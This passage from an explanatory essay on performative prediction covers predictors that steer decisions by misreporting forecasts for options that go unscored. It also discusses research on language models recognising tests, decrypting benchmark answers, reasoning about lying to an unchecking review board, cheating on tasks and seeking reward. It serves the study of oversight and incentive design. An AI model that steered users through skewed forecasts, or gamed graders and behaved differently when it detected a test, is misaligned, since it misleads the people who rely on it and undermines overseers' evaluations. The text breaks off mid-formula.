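These results describe the forecast that scores best, but a system may not learn to give it. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that several training methods lead to self-consistent forecasts instead, because they hold the outcome fixed while improving the forecast. Retraining, one of these methods, would end at 0.1 in the bank example if the first forecast was below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it was above. The final forecast is accurate, and the predictor has not chosen it to serve a motive, but whether the bank survives may depend on the first forecast. In 2026, researchers were still proposing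 ways to choose among self-consistent forecasts.

Forecasts can also match the outcomes that follow their publication and still be of little use. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a learner can always find such self-consistent forecasts efficiently if it may choose them partly at random, even when outcomes respond with sudden jumps. He also showed that these forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the worst possible accuracy score. In the extreme case where people always make the probability they hear come true, a forecast of 0.5 for everyone would be perfectly self-consistent but would turn every outcome into a coin toss.

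### One forecast for each response

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, applied these concerns to large language models, which they proposed to treat as predictors of the world. They gave the example of a model whose prediction of a stock market fall leads people to sell and so causes the fall. A model that maximized accuracy would favour worlds that are easy to predict, and they saw no reason to expect such worlds to be good for people. The training data didn't determine whether a model would behave this way, because the model's forecasts had never influenced the historical text it learned from. Training therefore neither rewarded nor punished accounting for that influence.

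Their first remedy, which resembled the counterfactual oracle, was to ask the model to predict a world in which people had agreed to ignore its output if a random number generator gave a certain result, and the generator had given that result. They were pessimistic about this because the model might assign a higher probability to a deceptive AI having tampered with the generator than to the result occurring by chance. Other AI systems might also work out what the model would have predicted and tell people anyway. They were more hopeful about asking the model about worlds without any powerful AI, or about the past, which a forecast can't change.

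Unlike the work above, action-conditional forecasts tell the factory owner which repair to order. Hudson, a co-author of both 2023 papers, went on to study them. The owner's original question had no correct answer because the forecast changed her action, which changed the outcome. If she asks about each repair separately, the answer "0.75 if you overhaul it, 0.05 if you patch it" stays correct whatever she does next. The counterfactual oracle's answer is then one more conditional forecast, for the case in which she ignores the advice.

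This works only if the forecast has no other way to influence the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank might be able to stop its forecasts from causing defaults by asking for the risk of default at each interest rate. Even then, borrowers may change their payment habits to get a better forecast. The action also has to be specific enough. If "overhaul" doesn't specify the contractor, the forecast might affect which one the owner hires, and so how well the overhaul turns out.

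Even when conditioning works perfectly, the forecast still determines which action she takes, so the incentive to steer that Othman and Sandholm found in 2010 remains. Steering can be much harder to notice than the newspaper's exaggeration, because a predictor that steered her to the patch would have an accurate record. If a newspaper published 0.80 for many companies like the owner's, the exaggeration would eventually show, because only 72.5 percent of them would survive.

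Under some decision rules, the predictor can gain even if its forecast for the chosen action is also wrong. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, the true probability of the outcome is 0.5 under one action and 0.25 under the other. Honest forecasts lead to the first action and an expected score of −0.25. Reporting 0.4 for both leads to the second action and an expected score of −0.21, although the forecast for that action is off by 0.15.

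## What a predictor must know about its role in order to steer

Most of the examples so far assume a predictor that works out which report will score best. To steer the factory owner toward the patch in this way, it needs to know more than how machines wear out. It must know, or at least suspect, that:

- its forecast affects which repair she chooses;
- she ranks the forecasts in roughly a certain way;
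- the outcome of one repair is easier to predict than the outcome of the other;
- she will never score the forecast for the repair she rejects;
- she has yet to decide, so the case doesn't come from a record of old decisions.

### If one of these facts is missing

Suppose the predictor thinks the owner has already made up her mind, but doesn't know which repair she chose. Its report then can't change which forecast she will score, so it does best by giving honest forecasts for both repairs.

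A predictor that has her ranking backwards would also report honestly. If it thinks she wants a breakdown, perhaps to claim on the insurance, it expects honest forecasts to lead her to the patch, so it has no reason to lie. Those forecasts instead lead her to order the overhaul. But a rough idea of her ranking is enough to steer her, because the forecast for the option she rejects is never scored and can be as extreme as necessary. If the predictor can claim that an overhaul would burn down the factory, it doesn't have to know how she weighs cost against noise.

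The owner can't hide from the predictor how predictable each repair is, because answering her question requires a probability for each one. The predictor can use those probabilities to work out which repair would earn it the higher score.

The decision maker may be able to change the predictor's beliefs about which forecasts will be scored. Suppose a neighbour has an identical machine and might try whichever repair she rejects. If he does, she can score both forecasts. Under the quadratic rule, steering no longer raises the expected score once the predictor puts the chance of this above about 27 percent.

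In a record of old decisions, the repair and its outcome are already fixed, so a predictor that mistakes a live case for an old one will report its true estimate. If it instead mistakes an old case for a live one and reports 0.01 for the overhaul, it loses about 1.1 points when the record shows that the owner overhauled the machine, whereas steering in a live case gains only 0.28. Language models often must infer which kind of case they have been given. Hubinger and colleagues describe the date of a model's data as a hidden variable that the model must estimate, and they find it unclear whether a model trained only on the past will generalize to the future.

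### How sure the predictor has to be

A predictor will rarely be certain of all this, but it may steer anyway. In Othman and Sandholm's example, action A would succeed with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25. Suppose the predictor is scored by the logarithmic rule with natural logs, and the principal follows the forecast with probability λ and otherwise takes A because she has learned from someone else that it is better. The calculation is the same if λ is the predictor's estimate of the chance that the case is live, and the alternative is that it is an old record in which she took A.

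An honest predictor's expected score is −0.693, since she takes A whether or not she follows the forecast. A predictor that steers reports 0.25 for B and slightly less for A. If she follows the forecast, she takes B, and the expected score rises by 0.131 to −0.562. If she doesn't, she takes A, the predictor is scored on its false forecast for A, and the expected score falls by 0.144 to −0.837. Lying therefore raises the expected score only if 0.131λ is greater than 0.144(1 − λ), so λ, the probability that she follows the forecast, must exceed about 0.52.

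This threshold holds only if the predictor forecasts B honestly. It can raise its expected score by setting both forecasts to about 0.5 − 0.25λ, with B's very slightly higher. If the principal takes B with probability λ and A otherwise, this is her overall chance of success, so the forecast is right on average. The predictor's expected score is then what an honest forecast would get for an event with that probability, which is higher than for an event with probability 0.5 whenever λ is above zero.

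| λ | Gain from lying about A only | Forecast if both are shaded | Gain from shading both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.116 | 0.475 | 0.001 |
| 0.25 | −0.075 | 0.438 | 0.008 |
| 0.50 | −0.007 | 0.375 | 0.032 |
| 0.75 | 0.062 | 0.313 | 0.072 |
| 1.00 | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.131 |

Doubt therefore reduces the gain from steering but doesn't remove it. Halving λ cuts the gain to about a quarter, so a predictor that assigns only a small probability to its forecast affecting the decision gains very little by misreporting.

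Shading is also hard to spot. With λ at 0.5, both forecasts are about 0.375, and 37.5 percent of the principal's decisions succeed. She would notice the error only if she checked the outcomes of A and B separately.

### Hiding the principal's aims

The owner could try to hide from the predictor whether she wants the machine to run or to break down. Someone who wants a breakdown picks the repair with the lower forecast, so a predictor unsure of her aims is in the same position as if she chose between the repairs at random. The earlier result for random choice therefore applies here. With probabilities of 0.75 and 0.05 and the quadratic rule, steering no longer raises the predictor's expected score once it assigns at least a 21 percent chance to her wanting a breakdown. Unlike an owner who chooses at random, she always takes the repair she prefers.

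If the predictor considers both aims equally likely, each of the two repairs is equally likely to be chosen whatever it reports, so honesty is strictly best. With three repairs, a dishonest report can score higher. Suppose the repairs would succeed with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. If the predictor reports these honestly, she will choose the 0.6 repair or the 0.1 repair, depending on her aim, and the average quadratic score will be 0.67. If it instead reports 0.15 for the best repair, she will choose one of the other two, and the average will rise to 0.75.

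Oesterheld has pointed out that keeping the principal's utility function secret helps more when she pays for results. Suppose she asks for a full forecast for every action, takes the action whose forecast she likes best and pays by a proper decision scoring rule. Whatever her utility function is, no report then earns more in expectation than an honest one, so the predictor gains nothing by guessing her aims. If it has no idea what she wants, any lie might also lead her to a worse action and lower its pay. It therefore has a strict incentive to be honest about every action, which no decision scoring rule can provide when the predictor knows her utility function.

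Such complete ignorance is hard to arrange. The predictor can guess that the owner wants her machine to run, since nearly everyone who repairs a machine does, and the outcomes she asks about reveal more about her preferences. Once it has seen her choose a repair with a forecast of 0.75 over one with 0.05, it knows which outcome she prefers. Hiding her preferences also makes the advice less useful, since a predictor that doesn't know what she cares about can't concentrate on it or suggest better options.

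She could instead hide which forecasts she will use by mixing old decisions in with live ones. AI developers do something similar when they make tests look like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that starts from real conversations with a recently deployed model, partly so that the new model won't infer that it is in a test. If one case in ten were live and the predictor couldn't tell which, it would gain about a hundredth as much from steering in the example with A and B as it would if it knew the case was live. A capable model may be able to tell old cases from live ones, though.

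### What language models can work out

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models questions such as whether an interaction served a real need. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76 percent of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89 percent of the time. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than older ones from the same company.

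These figures imply that a transcript carries a fair amount of information about whether it comes from a test or real use. If the ratings for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width, a typical real transcript would move the best model from even odds to about 82 percent confidence that the use was real, and the weakest to about 62 percent. If λ were that high in the example above, even the cruder lie would benefit the predictor.

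However, Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because the questions included cues about what to look for. The models also responded to style. They rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by other models, and the identity of the writer explained about 11 percent of the variation in their ratings of real transcripts.

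A model may register the difference between a test and an ordinary conversation without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six open-weight models. In each, a simple linear measure separated test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet when the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs gave no sign of awareness. In the two models whose training stages they could compare, the distinction was present before any training as an assistant. A model trained only to predict text may therefore make the same distinction, and its owner can't rule this out by reading what it writes.

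Models can also infer much more specific facts. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model was being tested on finding obscure information on the web, recognized the test, and decrypted the answers.

A predictor has to reason about how the owner checks its answers in order to notice that she will never score some of its forecasts. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) found that such reasoning became more common in the o3 model during reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities. In one scenario, the model gave some answers privately and then had to send a copy to a review board. It reasoned that it could lie because the board couldn't check the copy, but then considered that a hidden evaluation might compare the two versions. Reviewers confirmed such reasoning in only about 0.03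 percent of sampled ChatGPT replies from real use, and none of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in real use.

A predictor may be wrong about how it is scored. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured substantially improved its results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was not. Likewise, a predictor that misunderstands how its owner scores it might tell lies that lower its score, or miss lies that would raise it.

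In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, from the same month, peralice (2026) added a line telling the model that its task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent of runs, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line also hints at what the test measures. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

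Anthropic's measurements suggest that this awareness often affects what its models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed those choices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that awareness of a grader grows during training and is lower in deployment.

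No model's forecast in these experiments decided what someone else would do. The results make it plausible that a current model could tell a live case from a test and form a theory about how it is scored. They don't show that it would connect its forecast for an overhaul with the owner's choice of a patch. But hiding information from a predictor looks like a weak safeguard, because newer models are better at working out what their users haven't told them. If a predictor didn't know the owner's aims, its long honest record is little evidence of what it would report once it had guessed them.

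### Selection needs no knowledge

These conditions apply to a predictor that steers on purpose. A process that selects predictors by how accurate their forecasts turn out to be can favour steering even if no predictor knows any of these facts.

Suppose many factory owners face the same choice between an overhaul and a patch. Some advisers assess both repairs correctly, while others believe that overhauls almost never work. Clients of the first group overhaul their machines, and these advisers average 0.625 under the quadratic rule. Clients of the second group patch theirs, the machines break down as forecast, and the advisers average 0.905. If owners hire the advisers with the best scores, most advisers will eventually be pessimists, even though they all report what they believe. Hudson lists this kind of economic competition among the ways AI predictors could come to influence outcomes,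 along with training methods that run many models in parallel and copy the most successful. Hiding the owners' preferences would not prevent this, because the pessimists never used them.

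## Whether training would produce a predictor that steers

Owners who hire whichever advisers score best can end up with pessimists, even though no adviser means to mislead them. Training an AI predictor can have a similar effect, because the trainer repeatedly adjusts the predictor in the direction that raises its score. Methods for calculating that direction differ in whether they count the forecast's effect on the owner's decision.

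### Five ways to train the same predictor

The table compares five training methods on the owner's decision, in which an overhaul would succeed with probability 0.75 and a patch with probability 0.05. For each method, it shows the two forecasts after training if the predictor starts out honest, and if it starts out giving an overhaul only a 1 percent chance of success. The trainer uses the quadratic rule throughout.

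| Training method | Starting from 0.75 and 0.05 | Starting from 0.01 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Old records of both repairs | Stays honest | Corrects the overhaul to 0.75 |
| Updates after each decision, treating the decision as given | Stays honest | Never corrects the overhaul |
| Reinforcement learning on the score received | Stays honest until it tries a report that reverses the ranking | Keeps steering |
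| Gradients passed through the decision | Drifts to 0.73 and 0.26 | Moves to 0 and 0.32 |
| Copying the most accurate predictors | Dies out if the group includes a pessimist | Spreads |

When a predictor is trained on old records, the repair and its outcome are fixed before it forecasts, so steering can't raise its score. Understating the overhaul lowers the score whenever the record shows one. But a predictor that reports its beliefs and one that works out which report will score best give the same forecasts on every record, so this training can't favor one over the other.

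The same is true of language models that learn forecasting by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers are already known, such as the news questions that Turtel and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring answers more common, but the model's answers cannot change events that have already happened. Reinforcement learning rewards steering only when forecasts affect the events they are scored on.

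Updating the predictor after live decisions doesn't reward steering either, if each update treats the decision as given. After each winter, the trainer moves the forecast for the repair the owner chose slightly toward the actual outcome and leaves the other forecast unchanged. This doesn't reward the predictor for having changed her choice. The method can still leave her with the wrong repair. If the initial forecast for the overhaul is too pessimistic, she never orders one, so no outcome corrects the forecast. A forecast that is too optimistic does get corrected, because she tries that repair and the outcome is worse than predicted.

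Such bad luck can be fairly likely. Suppose the principal in Othman and Sandholm's example, with success probabilities of 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, has tried each action once, and the predictor forecasts the average of the results so far. The chance that A failed and B succeeded is one in eight, and the forecasts are then 0 for A and 1 for B. The principal keeps choosing B, whose average falls toward 0.25 but never reaches 0 because of that first success, so the principal never tries A again. Occasional random trials of A would correct its forecast, so random choice is useful even with a predictor that has no motive to lie.

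Reinforcement learning on live decisions rewards steering. If the owner acts on the forecasts and the trainer scores the forecast for whichever repair she chooses, a report that moves her to the more predictable repair gets full credit for the easier prediction. Training may still be slow to turn an honest predictor into one that steers. The next table keeps the patch's forecast at 0.05 and varies the overhaul's.

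| Report for the overhaul | Repair taken | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (honest) | Overhaul | 0.625 |
| 0.50 | Overhaul | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | Overhaul | 0.125 |
| 0.06 | Overhaul | −0.327 |
| 0.04 | Patch | 0.905 |

A small misreport that doesn't change the decision lowers the expected score, so a predictor that varies its reports only slightly learns to report accurately. To discover steering, it has to try a report that rates the overhaul less likely to succeed than the patch. Close decisions require a much smaller misreport. If the probabilities of success are 0.30 and 0.28, understating the higher one by a little over 0.02 changes the decision and raises the expected score by 0.017. The predictor would therefore probably learn to steer first in close decisions, where steering does little harm. Steering could then carry over to decisions where it does great harm.

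Some systems learn the forecast and the decision together. The trainer builds a model of how the owner responds and calculates how a small change in each forecast would alter the final score, including any change in her choice. Let *r* be the probability that she orders the overhaul, and let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the expected scores of the forecasts for the overhaul and the patch when she takes that repair. The total expected score is *rS*₁ + (1 − *r*)*S*₂. Its slope in the overhaul's forecast *p*₁ is

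*r* × (slope of *S*₁) + (slope of *r*) × (*S*₁ − *S*₂).

Updates that treat the decision as given use only the first term, which is zero when the forecast is honest. The second term is negative at the honest forecast, because a higher forecast makes her more likely to order the overhaul, and *S*₁ (0.625) is lower than *S*₂ (0.905). Training that includes the second term therefore lowers the overhaul's forecast and, by the same reasoning, raises the patch's.

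The figures in the first table assume that the owner chooses the overhaul with probability 1/(1 + e^(−5(*p*₁ − *p*₂))), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the forecasts for the overhaul and the patch. With honest forecasts, she orders an overhaul 97 percent of the time. After training moves the forecasts to 0.73 and 0.26, she orders one 91 percent of the time. Most of the distortion is in the patch's forecast, because she chooses the patch so rarely that errors in its forecast barely reduce the predictor's average reward. If she always chose the repair with the higher forecast, a small change in a forecast would almost never alter her choice, and by this calculation training would not push the predictor toward steering.

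Copying the most accurate predictors can produce one that steers, even if no predictor models the owner or discovers anything during training. If one predictor in a group happens to be pessimistic, it scores higher than the honest ones, and its copies replace them.

### Selection experiments from 2020

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike tested this kind of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They asked whether a learner that normally ignores its influence on future data would begin to exploit it when the training method changed but the measure of performance did not. They added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20 percent with copies of learners from the best 20 percent, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate.

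In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the intended answer is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero on the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes all of the other number's variance on the next round. Ordinary gradient descent reduces only the current error, and a learner trained with it settled on the intended answer. With population-based training and a large population, learners often predicted more than 0.5. The method copied these learners because their rounds were easier to predict when it compared them with others.

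The second test was a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. The researchers set the learning algorithm to consider only the current reward, so they expected agents to always defect, and agents trained the ordinary way did. But an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. Population-based training copies the agents with the higher rewards, and it often produced cooperation. Larger populations and more frequent copying made this more common.

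Cooperation is a failure here because the designers had tried to build an agent that ignores its effect on later rounds. Agents cooperated even when the method compared them after every step, which left no time for cooperating to pay off before the next comparison. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to be receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation when the method compares agents.

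Correlation can mislead a single learner as well. In three of five runs of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, the agent went on cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. These runs involved no copying between agents and put no weight on future rewards. Since the agent usually repeated its previous move, most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, which made cooperation look better than it was. Five runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that putting no weight on future rewards doesn't guarantee that an agent will act as if it ignores them.

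As a remedy, the researchers proposed *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. Any benefit from changing one copy then goes to the next learner to arrive there. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour in both tests to nearly its ordinary level. The main exceptions were small groups whose learners were compared very often. With ten learners and a comparison after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

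Context swapping didn't work in a more realistic simulation, in which a small neural network recommended news articles and predicted users' clicks. By design, seeing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw returned more often. With population-based training, the network became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60 percent, so a test on a weak predictor could miss an effect that would appear in a stronger one.

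Context swapping would not protect the factory owner either. In the experiments, the benefit of changing the environment arrives one step later, after the learner has been moved to a different environment. But a forecast that makes her choose the patch is scored on that same patch, so the trainer can't move the predictor before it benefits from its influence. The trainer would have to prevent that influence from affecting how the predictor is updated or selected, as consequence-invariant training attempts to do.

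### What old text leaves undecided

Large language models first learn by predicting text that people have already written. This training neither rewards nor penalizes a model for considering its own influence. Hubinger and colleagues therefore treat how the model behaves when its forecasts begin to influence events as a question of *generalization*, meaning how it extends what it has learned to cases unlike its training data.

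The training text does contain examples of people considering their influence. A writer who predicts a bank run may discuss how depositors will react to the prediction, and a model has to follow that reasoning to predict what the writer says next. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model might apply the same reasoning to its own forecasts in several ways. It might follow the chain of reactions for a few steps and then make a rough guess, look for a self-consistent forecast, or choose the forecast that makes the outcome easiest to predict. They consider it plausible and dangerous that models will try to maximize accuracy, but they don't assume it.

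Different internal processes could produce the same accurate text predictions. One model might predict what its data source will show and report that. Another might be an agent that selects whichever output minimizes its error. The two give the same answers on old text. For a live repair, the reporting model would give the overhaul a probability of 0.75, while the error-minimizing agent might put it below 0.05.

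Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to expect language models to be some kind of predictor. Predicting text requires a detailed understanding of the world, but once a model has that understanding, the goal of predicting accurately is simple to add. A goal like satisfying human preferences is much harder to specify, so training has more room to instill a different goal that only looks right. This argument makes it less likely that a model secretly pursues an unrelated aim. The model could still be either a predictor that reports its expectations or one that minimizes its error, because both are simple and both fit the training data.

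Making the model *myopic* would not remove the incentive to steer either. A myopic model makes each prediction as good as possible without sacrificing accuracy now for accuracy later, so it would not arrange to get easier questions next year. But steering the owner raises the score of the same forecast that does the steering, and Hubinger and colleagues note that even a myopic predictor can gain by making the world more predictable.

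Language models may not be fully myopic. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a model's calculations at one word feed into its predictions of later words, so training shapes them to improve accuracy over the whole passage. That rewards preparation, such as noting a detail that will matter in the next paragraph, but not changing what comes next, because the rest of the passage is the same whatever the model predicts. But Hubinger and colleagues warn that if people feed a model's predictions back into it one after another, an agent-like model might choose early predictions that make the later ones easier.

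There is also reason to doubt that training on old text would produce steering. To steer, a predictor has to estimate how each possible report would change the owner's choice, then compare the resulting scores. This extra work never improves a forecast on old records, so training does not directly reward it. However, a model that predicts human behaviour already needs some ability to plan, since people plan. Hubinger and colleagues worry that later reinforcement learning could lead the model to use this ability to choose its own outputs.

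Developers usually apply reinforcement learning after the first stage, for instance to make a model more helpful. Hubinger and colleagues think it is plausible but uncertain that such a model would still be a predictor, now predicting what a helpful assistant would write. To make this more likely, they suggest continuing some ordinary text prediction during reinforcement learning, or penalizing the model for moving too far from its original predictions.

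They also proposed a direct test in which researchers tell a model either that people will act on its prediction or that they will ignore it, then check whether it favours simple experiments when told that people will act. Simple experiments usually have more predictable results, so a model that steers toward easy predictions would favour them only when its answer could affect which experiment is run.

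A positive result might not reflect any concern for accuracy, because human scientists also propose simpler experiments when they know that someone will have to carry them out, and the model might be imitating them. The owner's decision allows a cleaner test, in which researchers ask for forecasts for both repairs and vary only whether the model believes she will follow them. Her plans don't affect how well either repair would work, so an honest predictor should give the same two forecasts in both cases. A predictor that steers would lower the overhaul's forecast only when it expected her to follow its forecasts.

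Finding no steering in a model trained only on text would be weak evidence that the same model wouldn't steer after reinforcement learning. The main experiments on that later stage vary what the model believes its grader rewards, not whether it believes anyone will act on its forecasts.

### Models that follow their grader

The grader in these experiments is the automatic process that scores a model's outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* defines *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without seeking reward in this sense, just as an honest forecaster can score well on old records without thinking about the scoring rule.

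To measure this, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. They put the preferences in training documents because a capable model may treat a preference stated in its instructions as a test, and then do whatever it predicts the tester wants.

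They applied this method to OpenAI's o3 at different points in a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9 percent figure is as important as the 87 percent one, because a developer who tested the later version while it believed that honesty was rewarded would have seen a model that almost always kept its word. In a separate set of 14 coding evaluations, the model also became more likely to side with the grader as training went on. Its responses to conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more sensitive to anyone's stated wishes.

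A model trained to cheat on tests for a higher reward also followed its grader's preference more. The researchers measured a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained this way. Its behaviour shifted toward the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

But reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model seek reward. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the o3 finding on Olmo 3 and did not see the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This was one person's project on a training course, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, so it doesn't show that the o3 result was wrong.

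These results suggest a route to steering that the comparison of training methods leaves out. Reinforcement learning on old questions doesn't reward steering, but it might still teach a model to reason about its grader. If someone then used the model for live decisions and kept scoring it for accuracy, the model might infer that a false forecast for the overhaul would go unscored. That inference would require knowledge of its role, as all deliberate steering does, and no experiment on o3 or Olmo involved a forecast that guided someone's choice.

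The document method could fill this gap. One copy of a forecasting model would learn that graders check only the forecast for the option the user takes, and another would learn that they check the forecasts for every option. A model that reports its beliefs would give the same forecasts in both cases. A reward-seeking model might make the overhaul look worse only if it had learned that forecasts for rejected options go unchecked.

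### Which habits spread during training

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a habit of steering in a model that never reasons about graders. The Price equation from evolutionary biology describes how a trait spreads. If offspring inherit the trait unchanged, its average level rises when it correlates with the number of offspring, even if it doesn't affect that number. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning, with reward in place of the number of offspring.

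Its simplest experiment uses a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions for each. The reward depends on a hidden quality of the action. Each action also has a trait that is correlated with this quality but does not affect the reward. During training, traits that were positively correlated with reward became more common, and negatively correlated ones became rarer.

By this reasoning, steering would spread only if it was associated with higher average scores across all training decisions. Suppose each decision offers two actions whose probabilities of success are random numbers between 0 and 1. Under the quadratic rule, an honest predictor averages 0.667. A predictor that always gets the worse action chosen also averages 0.667, because its gains and losses cancel out. One that steers only toward easily predicted outcomes averages 0.75. Training would therefore favour a selective habit,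 such as playing down any option whose result is hard to predict, which a user might mistake for caution.

How much training strengthens a habit depends on the habit's starting frequency as well as its advantage in score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to predict how reinforcement learning will change a model's behaviour, using how often each behaviour occurs beforehand and how much reward it earns. In its formula, each update increases a behaviour in proportion to its frequency times its average advantage in score.

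In the owner's case, steering scores 0.28 higher than honesty, about two thirds of the ordinary spread in an honest predictor's scores. That is a large advantage, but if steering reports made up only one answer in a thousand, their boost under the formula would be about 1/250 of what it would be if they made up half, and if the model never produced them, they would get no boost.

Before starting reinforcement learning, developers could measure how often a forecaster ranks a better action below a more predictable one, and how much this raises its score. *Beam Model Technical Report* used such predictions to design filters and reward changes that suppressed unwanted habits, such as unnecessary formatting. Formatting is visible in every answer, but to detect a false forecast for an untaken action, developers need to know how that action would have turned out, which usually requires a simulation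 or a random trial.

Training on a variety of tasks reinforces a strategy that works in many of them more than a trick that works in only one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives this as a reason to expect more reward-seeking as developers expand reinforcement learning. Such arguments have mostly been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test these arguments against each other.

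### Accurate medical models that harm patients

Even if no training method rewards steering, users may still keep harmful predictors. The clearest examples come from medicine, because hospitals often judge a model by how well it predicts their patients' outcomes.

Some harmful models would make prediction errors that reveal the harm. Krueger and colleagues recall a case in which records showed that pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk than others. Doctors had treated them more aggressively, which lowered their risk. If a hospital had used the forecasts to treat them less aggressively, more of them would have died than the model predicted, and the error would have shown in the model's record.

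Other models cause harm that confirms their forecasts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts how long cancer patients will live. It predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so doctors might decide that radiotherapy is unlikely to be worthwhile for them. But fast-growing tumours can respond especially well to radiation. If they do, the doctors are withholding it from the patients it would help most, and those patients die sooner, as the model forecast.

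Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of patients with slow-growing and fast-growing tumours and treats all its patients at first. After a year, 70 percent of the slow group and 40 percent of the fast group are alive, and the model learns these rates. The hospital then stops treating anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 50 percent, and survival in the fast group falls to, say, 15 percent.

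| Measure | Everyone treated | Fast group untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 15% |
| Chance that the model ranks a survivor above a non-survivor | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Honest quadratic score for the fast group | 0.520 | 0.745 |

The third row is a common measure of a medical model's accuracy, with ties counted as half. It improves because the two groups now differ more. The forecast of 40 percent for the fast group is too high at first, but after the hospital retrains the model on its new patients, the forecast falls to 15 percent and matches the records exactly. The model is then accurate by every measure in the table, and the hospital has no sign that a quarter of the fast group has died for lack of treatment.

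Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such models exist under general conditions. They also show that a model whose probabilities match the outcomes both before and after a hospital adopts it can't have improved anyone's care, because the outcomes it predicts have not changed. A useful model should change some of those outcomes, which would make some of its original forecasts wrong.

The cancer model's forecasts are based on its data, and its training never rewarded it for influencing a doctor. The hospital does the selecting when it keeps the model for its accuracy, much as factory owners do when they rehire the pessimists. To detect the harm, the hospital would have to compare survival between patients whose doctors see the forecasts and similar patients whose doctors don't, ideally by assigning patients to the two groups at random.

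## Zero-sum competition between predictors, 2023 to 2025

A principal who can't choose actions at random, and doesn't want to pay for results, can hire a second predictor. In 2023, Hudson proposed scoring predictors against each other, so that none of them gains when the outcome becomes easier to predict. In the version published at the AI conference AAAI in 2025, Hudson proves that this competition lets the principal keep a symmetric scoring rule, always take the action that looks best, and still reward honest predictions about that action. Othman and Sandholm had shown that this is impossible with one predictor. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) lists such competition, along with decision scoring rules and proxy targets, as a way to keep a forecast informative when the forecast determines the action.

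### Subtracting the rival's score

Each predictor gives a forecast for every action. The principal takes one action, observes the outcome, and scores every predictor's forecast for that action with a symmetric, strictly proper rule *s*. Each predictor then receives its own score minus the average score of its rivals. With *n* predictors, predictor *i* receives

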